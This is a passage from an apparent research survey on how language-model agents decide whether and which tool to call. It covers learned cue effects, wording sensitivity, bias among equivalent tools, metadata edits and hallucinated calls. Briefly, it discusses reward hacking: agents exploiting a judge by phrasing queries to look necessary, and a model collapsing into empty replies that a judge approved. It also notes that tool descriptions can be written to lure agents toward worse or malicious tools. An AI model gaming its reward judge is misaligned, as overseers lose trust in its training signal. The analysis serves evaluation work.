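A habit that forms during reinforcement learning in one model family may not form in another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

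### How strong the link has to be

In those experiments, every cued question in training was of the same kind, which rarely happens in real data. Yang and colleagues weakened the link for one cue, the answer tags, by also attaching it to some maths problems. At 80% correlation, for example, four in five of the training questions with the tags needed a search.

| Share of cued questions that called for a search | Cue effect on DeepMath (points) | Cue effect on GSM8K (points) |
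|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect disappears between 80% and 70%. If this holds generally, developers could prevent such shortcuts by pairing each format or tag with several kinds of task. But the table covers only one cue, with one run per row. At 50%, the tags carried no information about the task, yet the effect on DeepMath was still 2.1 points, which gives some idea of the noise. More seeds might show a gradual decline instead of a sharp drop, and a cue with a stronger prior association might still have an effect at 70%. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold applies to other cues and larger training runs.

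### Whether the shortcut shows in the accuracy

The `WEB_INDEX` label results support Yang and colleagues' warning that evaluating only final answers can miss a shortcut. On GSM8K, the label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have had little reason to investigate.

With the answer tags, by contrast, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, although searches rose by only 9.5 points. The model trained without cues scored 89.2% with or without the tags, so the tags themselves didn't make the problems harder. Even if every extra search had ruined a correct answer, that would explain at most 9.5 of the 11.8 points lost. Training with the tags must also have changed something else, perhaps how the model reasoned or wrote its final answer. On DeepMath, accuracy fell by 8.6 points when the tags were present,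 but it also fell by 5.2 points in the model trained without them.

Accuracy also matters for the no-advantage condition in their definition. Yang and colleagues inferred from the type of question that searching gave no advantage, but didn't test this by forcing or preventing searches. That assumption is safe for most school-level arithmetic but less safe for DeepMath, where a search could find a useful theorem.

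In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran every question once with no tool and once with a compulsory call, then compared the scores. In one task, models described people, places and other subjects taken from real chats. A web search improved 44% of the weak answers GPT-OSS-120B had given on its own, but worsened 32% of the good ones. How often an unneeded search does harm depends on the task.

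### A reward for necessary calls

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each needless call. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, saw the question, the name of the tool and the agent's input to it. It judged whether a competent model would need that tool to answer correctly. The total reward was

R = (1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of calls judged unnecessary).

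A correct answer after one needless search earned 0.5 instead of 1. After two needless searches it earned 0, the same as a wrong answer with no calls.

With this reward, the cue effects on maths problems fell to between 0.0 and 0.3 points. Accuracy mostly held up. On GSM8K with the `WEB_INDEX` label, it was 92.8%, compared with 86.8% for the model trained without cues. The exception was DeepMath with the same label, where it was 55.2%, compared with 59.0%. That gap may be noise, but it doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' statement that accuracy was preserved or improved.

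The result doesn't show whether the agent learned *when* to search. Its search rate on maths problems fell to nearly zero with and without the cue, as it should have, but an agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same figures. Yang and colleagues report this version's results only for maths, which can't separate the two explanations. If the agent still searched on factual questions, the reward had taught it to distinguish the tasks.

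One weakness of the judge is that it applies the same standard of competence to every agent, although the work of Cheng and colleagues in the previous section shows that whether a tool is necessary varies between models. This hardly matters when an agent uses web search for a sum, but it could distort training when the tool is a calculator, because the judge's instructions class tool calls for trivial arithmetic as unnecessary. Suppose a weak model gets some calculation right 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with the calculator. If the judge labels the call unnecessary, the average reward is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 with the calculator and 0.4 without it, so training would teach the model not to use the calculator even though it doubles the model's accuracy.

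Stronger models may not be reliable judges either. Wu and colleagues tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.5, could tell when they themselves needed help, and found frequent errors in both directions. Judging another model's needs is arguably harder. On the description task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no searches and 0.85 when it chose for itself, searching on 32% of items. Choosing the better outcome for each item in hindsight would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39%. GPT-5.5 searched nearly that often, but largely on the wrong items. Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is luck, because answers vary and taking the better of two raises the score even if searching doesn't help.

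Agents can also learn to exploit a judge. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors in a reward mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can trigger on purpose may ruin it. In one experiment they review, a model-based judge of maths answers sometimes approved empty replies, and the model being trained collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty replies. The necessity judge reads a search query that the agent wrote, so an agent might learn to phrase queries to make a search seem essential, although the judge is instructed not to assess the query in isolation. There was no sign of this in 30 training steps, but the collapses to empty replies became fixed within about 170 steps, so a longer run would be a better test.

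Comparing outcomes with and without the tool, as Wu and colleagues do, would avoid asking a judge whether the tool is needed. It would also account for each agent's ability, but it would require extra runs for every question.

### Cues that nobody planted

Yang and colleagues showed that training on data with a deliberately added cue can create a cue effect. Ordinary models may have cue effects too. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) changed a single verb in coding requests to Qwen3-8B. The model often called a tool when asked to "write" a function, but often replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. Although the edit is minimal, it doesn't cleanly test a surface cue, because discussing a function is a different task from writing one.

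In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the same questions in five wordings. The questions covered molecules, graphs (networks of points and links), music, financial tables and mathematics. The wordings differed in phrasing, the order of their parts and the closing instruction about answer format, and none mentioned tools. For molecules and graphs, the tools computed the answer directly, so calling one was nearly always a good idea.

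To call a tool, the model wrote a line with the word "CALL" and the tool's name, and a program added the result to the text. In one case the question was how many non-hydrogen atoms a molecule had. Qwen3-8B called the right tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

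Across all the molecule questions, Qwen3-8B's call rate was 43 points higher under the wording that produced the most calls than under the one that produced the fewest. On graph questions, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third of runs under another. These gaps aren't directly comparable with the cue effects above, because each is the largest difference among five wordings, while the cue effects compare two wordings chosen in advance. Testing more wordings could widen these gaps but not narrow them.

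The missed calls lowered accuracy. Let c be a model's call rate under some wording, and let a₁ and a₀ be its accuracy in runs with and without a call. Then

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀).

On the molecule questions, accuracy when the model called the tool (a₁) was between 97% and 100%. If a₁ is 98% and accuracy without a call (a₀) is 50%, a fall in the call rate from 90% to 50% lowers overall accuracy from 93% to 74%. The formula alone doesn't prove that the missing calls cause the errors, because a model may skip the tool on harder questions. That explanation is unlikely, though, because in a control condition where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the tool's result straight into the prompt, no model's accuracy varied by more than 6 points across wordings on the molecule, graph and music questions.

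The wording could change which model scored higher. On molecules, in 4 of the 15 pairs of models, one model led by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed by more than 5 under another. This didn't happen in any pair when the models had no tools.

### What remains without the output clause

In the multiple-choice tasks, the wording that reduced tool calls most ended with "Respond with only the option letter." Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reran the test with the same closing sentence on every wording, using three of the six models and Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from an earlier generation. The table shows the gap in call rate, in percentage points, between the wordings with the most and fewest calls.

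| Model | Molecules, original endings | Molecules, same ending | Graphs, original endings | Graphs, same ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 35 | 10 | 21 |
| Phi-4 | 27 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 8 | 69 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

The closing clause explains all the variation between wordings in how often Qwen2.5-72B called a tool. With the original endings, the model called a tool in at most 3% of runs under the letter-only wording and at least 61% under the other wordings. When the wordings shared an ending, it called a tool in every run. The clause also explains most of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B.

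It is debatable whether this was a surface cue. In this set-up a tool call was a line of text, so a model that took "only the option letter" literally had a reason not to write one. The user presumably meant the instruction to apply only to the final answer, and a model that understood this would have called the tool first. The failure looks more like an overly literal reading of an instruction than the arbitrary association in the experiments with planted cues.

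That explanation doesn't work for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, whose call rates still varied by 21 to 35 points once every wording ended the same way. The wordings then differed only in phrasing and layout, which don't affect whether a tool can count atoms. The description of the tools also mattered. With a second version of the description, the two models' call rates on molecules varied by only 6 or 7 points across the original wordings, and both models called a tool in at least 94% of runs. With a third version, the rates still varied by 30 points or more.

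Developers more often use a model's native interface, in which a tool call is a structured message rather than a line of text. The native interface removed the problem on molecules, where Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B called a tool every time. The problem remained where the tools supplied only part of the answer. Mistral-Small-24B's call rate ranged from 28% to 90% on financial tables, and Qwen3-8B's ranged from 24% to 84% on mathematics. Qwen3-8B's 60-point range was much wider than its 9-point range with plain-text calls.

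Qwen3 models with 14 billion or more parameters called tools almost regardless of wording on the molecule, graph and music questions. Size alone can't explain this, since the 72-billion-parameter model from the earlier generation had the widest ranges. None of the models in the study is close to the strongest available in late 2026, so these figures show that unplanted cue effects exist but not how common they are in current agents. They also don't show how the effects arose, because the study didn't control the models' training data.

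The study also shows that the cue-effect formula, which takes the difference between two average rates, can give a result near zero even when a cue changes many individual choices. On graph questions, Mistral-Small-24B's overall call rate varied by only 6 points across the wordings, yet on 38% of the items it called a tool under some wordings and not under others. These changes largely cancelled out in the overall rate. A tester should therefore also count the pairs in which the agent switched, in each direction. Some switching happens by chance, and the tester can estimate how much by repeating the unchanged request.

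## Choosing between tools that do the same job

The tests in the previous section changed the request. A tester can also change the tools, by offering the agent a list of tools that can all do the requested job equally well. Suppose five services supply the same exchange rates, and a user asks for the rate from francs to yen. The task gives the agent no reason to prefer any one service. If the agent keeps picking the same one, the preference must come from something else, such as the wording of the metadata, the order of the list, or information about that service in the model's training data.

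With equivalent tools, the tester doesn't have to decide which choice is right. However, the agent sees only metadata, which can give it a sensible reason to prefer one tool even when all of them run the same code. For example, only one of the five services might explain which currency codes it accepts. A stable preference therefore shows that something other than the task's requirements affects the choice, but further tests are needed to show whether it is a surface cue.

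### Total variation distance

Over many runs, an agent with no preference would spread its choices evenly. Total variation distance measures how far an agent's actual choices are from that even split. For K tools with selection rates p₁ to p_K (the share of runs in which the agent picks each one), the distance is

δ = ½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|.

With five tools, an even split gives each a rate of 0.20. Here is the calculation for an agent that strongly favours one of them:

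| Tool | Selection rate | Difference from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Half of 0.80 is 0.40, so 40% of the choices would have to move from tool A to tools C, D and E for an even split. The formula halves the total because it counts each of those choices twice, once as a surplus for A and once as a shortfall for another tool.

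The largest possible distance, for an agent that always picks the same tool, is 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of tools. This is 0.8 with five tools and 0.5 with two, so distances from lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable. A short test can also make an unbiased agent look biased, because chance raises the distance. An agent that picked at random among five tools would show an average distance of about 0.24 over 10 runs and 0.04 over 500.

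The same formula can measure position bias, the tendency to choose a tool because of its place in the list, if p₁ to p_K are the rates for each place. The tester then has to vary the order of the tools. Blankenstein and colleagues ran every request five times and rotated the list between runs, so that each tool appeared once in each place. An agent that always picks the same tool then scores 0.8 for tool bias and 0 for position bias, and one that always picks the first tool listed scores the reverse.

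### Tool bias and position bias in seven models

Blankenstein and colleagues took their tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers sell access to online services. They searched for tools with similar metadata, had GPT-4 flag any that couldn't do the same job as the rest, and refined the groups by hand. This produced 10 groups of five tools, for jobs such as weather forecasting, translation and geocoding (finding the coordinates of an address). For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five tools could serve, and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider. Each model saw the requests with the tools listed in five different orders, making 500 choices per group, and the researchers ran the test three times.

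| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

Blankenstein and colleagues take the averages to mean that roughly 30% to 40% of the choices would have to move to make the split fair. This understates the bias, because an agent that always picked the same tool would average only 0.4, as would an agent that always picked whichever tool came first. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4.1 mini come close to 0.4.

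In most groups, either tool bias was high and position bias low, or the reverse. When no tool clearly dominated, the models relied more on the order of the list. This fits the idea that they use position partly as a tie-breaker.

All the models except GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA, five of the seven, tended to favour the same tools. This agreement could come from similar training text or from real differences in how clearly the providers describe their tools, since any competent reader would respond to those differences. Unrelated quirks of individual models wouldn't produce it.

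Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0 to 2 lowered GPT-3.5's average bias from about 0.350 to 0.285. Larger Qwen3 models were less biased than smaller ones. Rewording the system message changed which tools GPT-3.5 favoured but didn't remove the bias, so a preference measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

All seven models are now out of date, but position bias is still strong in newer ones. In August and September 2026, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five picked the first one in 92% to 100% of runs. These tools were much more alike than the RapidAPI ones, so the high figures don't show that position bias has grown.

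### Scrambled metadata and extra training text

To find out where the preferences came from, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of the metadata with random text and repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5. They measured the effect of each edit as the total variation distance between the model's choices before and after it.

| Edit | Change in Gemini's choices |
|---|---|
| Scramble every tool description and parameter description | 0.450 |
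| Scramble only the description of each group's most popular tool | 0.419 |
| Swap the descriptions of the most and least popular tools | 0.338 |

Scrambling names had smaller and less consistent effects, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the smallest. These are averages, and the effects differed greatly between groups. In one group, swapping the two descriptions reversed the tools' popularity, while in another it changed very little.

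Gemini chose less evenly when the tool and parameter descriptions were scrambled to remove their meaning. Its choices were 0.42 to 0.43 from an even split, compared with 0.365 in the main test. An agent that relied only on the meaning of the descriptions would have had no basis for preferring any tool. Blankenstein and colleagues partly attribute the remaining preference to "residual, non-obvious priors", meaning preferences the model already had that people can't easily interpret. However, the scrambling left some fields of the parameter schemas intact, and the 2026 study by Li and colleagues suggests that those fields can matter a great deal.

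Such preferences may come from the text a model is trained on. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens (pieces of words) about one tool, a language detector called Text Language by API-Ninjas. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the text as blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting checklists that repeatedly mentioned the tool. The tool's selection rate rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and to 12.8% by the end.

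Yang and colleagues, in the previous section, created a cue effect by rewarding correct answers. Here, training a model on text about a tool was enough to raise its use of that tool, without any reward. Use rose twentyfold, but it started far below the 20% that an even split would give and was still below that at the end, so the tool did not become a favourite. The study also compared the trained model only with the same model before the extra training. A second model trained on the same amount of text about something else would show how much of the rise came from the text about this tool.

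### Choosing at random among suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simple way to reduce these biases: a small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and lists the tools that can do the job, and a program then picks one at random. With GPT-4.1 mini as the main model, this lowered tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079. Some of the remaining bias is noise, since even random choices would average about 0.04 over 500 runs.

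A random draw favors no tool on the list, so the method's fairness depends on whether the small model lists the right tools. Blankenstein and colleagues tested this on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the small model listed, 99.6% were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two were suitable. If it tends to leave out the same tools each time, the selection will still be biased against them.

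The remedy takes the decision away from the main model but doesn't change that model's preferences. It also depends on every tool on the list being equally good. If one weather service is slower or less accurate than the rest, a random draw will keep sending users to it.

### Edited descriptions of identical tools

The tools in the RapidAPI groups differ in many ways and may not work equally well. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by copying tools in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, the published version of the preprint on tool descriptions cited earlier. They used items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard benchmark, each pairing a request with one suitable tool, and added a second tool to each item with the same interface but an edited description. Each item had two versions, one with the original first and one with the edited copy first,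 so that any advantage of coming first would help each tool equally often.

Each tool's score was its correct usage rate, the share of items in which the model called the tool at least once with correct arguments and never with wrong ones. A model could call both tools on the same item, so the two rates could add up to more than 100%.

Assertive wording, such as telling the model to call the tool whenever possible, was the most effective kind of edit. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 used tools with such wording up to seven times as often as the originals. If it made exactly one call per item, that would be a split of 87.5% to 12.5%, which is 0.375 from an even split, out of a possible 0.5. Combining several edits raised the ratio above ten to one for both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Claims that a tool was "actively maintained" and mentions of brands such as Google also increased use,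 though it is debatable whether a developer's praise is a surface cue, as discussed earlier.

This seems to conflict with the RapidAPI results, where the number of promotional words in a tool's description barely predicted how often models chose it. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.13 across three models, which could easily be chance in a sample of 50 tools. The difference in method probably explains much of the conflict. RapidAPI tools differ in many other ways that can affect the choice, whereas between identical copies even a slight difference in the description can decide it.

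Faghih and colleagues compared the most effective edits across 17 models and found that larger models and models trained to reason step by step were still vulnerable. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B have since been superseded, so the sevenfold and tenfold figures may not apply to models of late 2026.

They suggest that agents should choose tools using records of past use. Records of whether earlier calls succeeded would tie the choice to what a tool does, but counts of how often agents called each tool would just feed existing preferences back into new choices.

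### Changing one field at a time

Li and colleagues wanted to know which part of the metadata matters most. They began with records of 367,174 tools available through the Model Context Protocol. The 169 tools named `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters between them, so real tools that share a name and do the same job often differ in their schemas.

The researchers built several versions of a tool for each of five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue or a pull request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An issue reports a problem, and a pull request proposes a change. Each list the models chose from had two, three or five tools that were identical except for one field and a random two-letter suffix that distinguished them. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and no tool actually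 ran.

Because position affects the choices too, Li and colleagues balanced the order of the tools and analysed the results with a conditional logit model. This is a standard statistical model of choices between options, and here it gives the probability that the agent picks tool i as

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

The terms have these meanings:

- xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the version of the field under test, such as a fuller description, and 0 if it has the other version.
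- β is the pull of that version. A positive value means that agents favour it, and 0 means that it makes no difference.
- γᵢ is the pull of place i in the list, compared with the last place, whose γ is 0.
- exp turns each tool's total pull into a positive score, and the sum over all tools j makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Everything else about the tools is the same, so it cancels out. Suppose there are two tools, β is 2, and the first position has a γ of 0.5. The tool with the favoured version gets 92% of the choices when it comes first and 82% when it comes second. In either position, the favoured version multiplies the tool's odds by e², or about 7.4. If β were 0, the first tool would get 62% of the choices whichever version it had.

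This table shows how often each kind of edit had a detectable effect in lists of three tools, with the email task as an example. An effect counts as detectable if the 95% confidence interval for its estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero.

| Field | Less common or shorter version | More common or fuller version | Estimates that exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
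| Server name | `message-server` | `email-server` | 19 of 29 |
| Tool name | `send_gmail` | `send_email` | 6 of 29 |
| Description | One short sentence | Also explains inputs and output | 21 of 30 |
| Parameter schema | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` | `to`, `subject`, `body` | 23 of 28 |

Schema edits also had the largest effects. Among the estimates that excluded zero, the median effect changed the odds by a factor of about 46 for schemas (3.82 in log-odds) and 4.4 for server names (1.48). Li and colleagues then made the two email tools differ in all four fields at once and tested every combination. The schema had the largest estimated effect for four of the five models, while Qwen3.7-Plus responded most to the description. In the four models with precise estimates, the schema had a larger effect than position.

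The missing estimates (two for schemas and one for each kind of name) reflect a limit of the method. In the issue task, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus chose a tool with the favoured schema every time. No finite β fits these choices best, because a larger value always fits better. The statistical model also fails when position determines every choice. With two order tools, Qwen3.7-Plus always picked the first, whichever field differed. Position outweighed the other differences, but it could have hidden a moderate preference. A β near zero is therefore good evidence of no effect only if the agent sometimes picks the later tool.

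The formula also assumes that a version affects the choice equally whatever the other tools look like, and for descriptions this was wrong. In the email task, when one tool of three had the fuller description, Gemini 3.5 Flash strongly favoured it (β = 3.50). When two of the three had it, Gemini favoured the tool with the short description (β = −1.83). It seems to have favoured whichever description differed from the other two, regardless of how informative it was. Pooling both cases gave β = 0.55, which suggests a modest preference for the fuller description that neither case showed.

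### Field names and the form of the request

The schema effects don't all have the same cause. In the field-name comparison mentioned earlier, the five models chose a tool with the field `receiver` over one with `to` in 35% to 51% of runs, but chose a tool with `recipient_id` over one with `to` in only 1% to 10%. Changing `body` to `text` made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an identifier, such as a customer number, while the requests supplied email addresses. To test this, they gave the corresponding fields of both tools the same descriptions. The models then chose the tool with `to` in 50% to 60% of runs, compared with 90% to 99% without the descriptions. A bias against the word itself would probably have persisted. The tools were equivalent, but the schema without descriptions gave some reason to think they weren't, so the preference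 was more a mistaken inference about meaning than a response to a surface cue.

The same caution applies to the finding that models prefer several separate fields to one field that groups them. In the issue task, models chose tools with separate fields in at least 93% of runs. But the other tool had a single field, `params_dict`, that accepted anything and didn't list what to put in it, so it was sensible to avoid that tool.

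The order task was a fairer test because both schemas had the same three inputs and differed only in that one wrapped them in an outer field. With two tools to choose from, GPT-5.4 mini chose the unwrapped version in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 76%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it in only 44%. The layout alone had a large effect on at least GPT-5.4 mini. Unwrapped fields may be easier to fill in correctly, which would be some reason to prefer them, but the study didn't run the tools, so it can't show whether they are.

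For pull requests, one schema had separate fields for a project's owner and name, and the other had a single `repository` field. Half of the requests gave the owner and name separately, and half gave them as one path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`. The table shows β for the schema with separate fields.

| Model | Owner and name given separately | One path given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.82 | 1.95 |
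| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.47 | 2.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.07 | 1.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 6.05 | −1.01 |

Every model's preference for separate fields weakened when the request supplied a single path, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the single field. A fixed preference would have made the two columns about the same, so the models must have compared the form of the request with the form of the schema. Four models still preferred separate fields when given a single path, but these may have seemed safer because the short description didn't mention that `repository` accepts a full path.

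### Why two studies disagree about parameters

Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the sentences that describe each parameter, which had the smallest effect of all their edits. Li and colleagues instead changed the parameters' names and structure, and found that this had a larger effect than any other edit they made. In their main schema comparisons, the parameters had no descriptions.

The edits also differed in which tools they affected. Scrambling the parameter descriptions of every tool in a group removes information from all of them, so it does not necessarily favor any of them. Li and colleagues gave one version to some tools and the other version to the rest, which creates a difference between competing tools. The RapidAPI tools also had distinct tool descriptions, which could still guide the choice once the parameter descriptions were useless, while Li and colleagues kept the tool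 descriptions identical.

The scrambling experiments also used different models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the 2026 study used five newer ones. Measuring how much that matters would require running both kinds of edit on the same tools and models. But the two results are compatible, and a statement such as "parameters have little influence" can't be tested without specifying whether "parameters" refers to names, structure or descriptions.

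### Reusing an earlier choice

The studies so far looked at one choice at a time, but an agent in a long conversation may need the same kind of tool repeatedly. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* (2026) introduces TBMT, a benchmark for this situation. In its experiments, a model's earlier choice of tool led it to reuse that tool later. The effect persisted even when other exchanges came in between, and sometimes led the model to pick a wrong tool.

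Reuse can be a reasonable choice rather than a bias. If the first call returned a sensible exchange rate, that is better evidence that the tool works than anything in its description. A user who compares two cities' forecasts may also want both from the same service. Reuse is clearly a fault only when the next request needs something the tool can't do, so the wrong selections are the most informative part of the finding.

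Total variation distance also doesn't detect reuse within a conversation. An agent might make its first choice at the rates in the earlier example, with 60% for tool A, and then stick to that choice for ten calls. Across many conversations, tool A would still get 60% of the calls, so the distance would be 0.40, the same as without reuse, even though each conversation used only one tool. To detect reuse, a tester can write the first call into the conversation, randomly vary which tool it used, and measure how much being used first raises a tool's selection rate in later calls.

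TBFAIR, a remedy proposed alongside the benchmark, finds the neurons (individual units of the network) that contribute to the biased choices and alters them. In the reported results, changing a small fraction of neurons significantly reduced the bias and preserved valid tool calls.

### Whether a preference between equals is an error

One objection to all these tests is that no choice between equally good tools can be wrong, so an agent can heavily favor one of them without ever failing a user.

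The objection is correct that a total variation distance of 0.40 isn't an error rate, and that an agent with a distance of 0 isn't necessarily better at its job. But testing with equivalent tools is useful for finding out which features can influence a choice, because the task gives the agent no reason to prefer one tool over another. It remains unknown how much those features matter when one tool is better.

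In a conditional logit model of a choice between two tools, u is how much more suitable the agent judges the better tool to be, and β is the strength of a surface cue that favours the worse one. If position has no effect, the agent picks the worse tool with probability 1 / (1 + exp(u − β)). When the agent judges the tools equally suitable (u = 0), a β of 2.3 gives odds of about ten to one in favour of the tool with the cue.

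| Advantage of the better tool (u) | Picks the other tool, no cue | Picks the other tool, cue in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal tools) | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 5% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% |

The same surface cue is harmless to an agent that sees a large difference between the tools, but causes many errors in an agent that sees only a modest difference. A test with equally suitable tools can't distinguish these agents.

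In the copy-recipient test by Li and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the two email tools differed only in an optional `cc` field, so they were equivalent unless the request called for a copy. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked whichever tool was listed first in 81% to 100% of runs. When it did, they picked the tool with `cc` in every valid run, regardless of order. As the objection would predict, strong position bias between equivalent tools caused no errors when the task gave the models a reason to prefer one.

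A misleading field name was harder to overcome. Li and colleagues repeated the test after renaming `to` as `recipient_id` in the tool that could send copies. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus still picked that tool every time a request asked for a copy. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro picked it in only 53% to 67% of runs. In the other runs, they chose a tool that couldn't send copies, so a preference that looked harmless when the tools were equivalent led to failures here.

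These three models' failures show that ambiguous metadata can lead a model to choose a tool that doesn't meet an explicit requirement, but they don't show that a meaningless cue can. A model that takes `recipient_id` to mean an internal identifier will conclude that the tool isn't usable in Suresh Babu and Iyer's sense, because the request doesn't supply one. It then has to choose between a tool that can't send the copy and one it thinks it can't call, so it isn't simply following a surface cue instead of the task.

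Favouring one tool over its equivalents can also do harm however well the agent reasons. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models chose some geocoding tools up to ten times as often as others, and many providers earn money for each call. They calculate that RapidAPI's nine billion monthly requests would be worth at least $270,000 a month to developers at the lowest recommended price, though agents make only an unknown share of those requests. Users lose out if the favoured tool is slower, more expensive or less accurate than its rivals. Developers who know which wording attracts agents can also add it to a worse or malicious tool.

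## Removing surface cues or setting them against the right tool

A test with equivalent tools can show that a feature sways an agent's choice, but not whether it would lead the agent to a worse tool. To test that, the tester needs a list in which only some tools suit the task. The tester can then remove a feature, such as the tools' names, and see whether the agent still finds the right tool. The tester can also create a cue conflict, in which a surface cue points to one tool and the meaning of the request points to another.

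### Replacing tool names with numbers

In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) removed the names from tools that answer questions about databases. They started with 11 real databases and a set of questions that each had a correct SQL query. They turned the queries into tool calls in three ways, producing three tool sets.

| Tool set | What the tools do | Tools available per question | Calls needed per question | Questions completed with original names | Effect of removing names |
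|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST-BIRD | Each answers one specific kind of question | 125 | 1 | 32–50% | Fell by about 3% |
| SLOT-BIRD | Seven general operations, such as filtering and sorting | 7 | 2.7 | 6–15% | Fell to nearly zero |
| SEL-BIRD | Narrower versions of those operations, plus one tool for each column of data | 49 | 2.9 | 5–17% | Fell to nearly zero |

The tool and call counts are averages, and the completion rates are for agents built on four 2024 models, including GPT-4o. Elder and colleagues replaced each tool name with a label such as `FUNC_7` and each argument name with one such as `ARG_2`, but kept the descriptions.

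The descriptions differed in quality between the tool sets, which is how Elder and colleagues explain why the agents seemed to rely on names in two of the sets and on descriptions in the other. One REST-BIRD description reads "Get free meal count ratio for a given county", so an agent can recognise that tool without its name. SEL-BIRD has tools called `sort_data_ascending` and `sort_data_descending`. The description of the ascending tool explains that it sorts data by a chosen key but doesn't give the direction, so even a careful person would need the name to know which way it sorts. In that case the name was a semantic reason for choosing the tool.

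The number of calls probably matters too. Suppose that removing the names lowers an agent's chance of making each call correctly from 90% to 60%. Its success rate falls by the same amount on a question that needs one call, but from 73% to 22% on a question that needs three, because every call has to be right. The agents were also already failing most questions in SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD, so a fall to nearly zero was a loss of at most 17 percentage points. Since the argument names were removed along with the tool names, some failures may come from calling the right tool with the wrong inputs.

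The small drop on REST-BIRD is easier to interpret. It shows that agents can choose tools by their descriptions when they have no other information. It doesn't show that they do so when names are available, since an agent might read descriptions only when it can't match names. Removing a feature measures whether an agent can manage without it, not how much weight the agent gives it when it's present. A tester who removes names should also check that people can still pick the right tool from the remaining text, because a failure may otherwise be due to inadequate metadata.

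### Withholding the whole tool list

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, removed the entire tool list. They gave six models 300 requests from public test sets and had each model write a tool call anyway, ten times per request. They then measured how strongly the model favoured one tool for a request q:

S(q) = (number of calls to the most common tool) / 10.

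Each model averaged between 0.61 and 0.78, so it typically wrote the same tool name in six to eight of its ten attempts. When Qi and colleagues gave the models a tool's name but not its parameters, the models also made up fairly consistent argument names.

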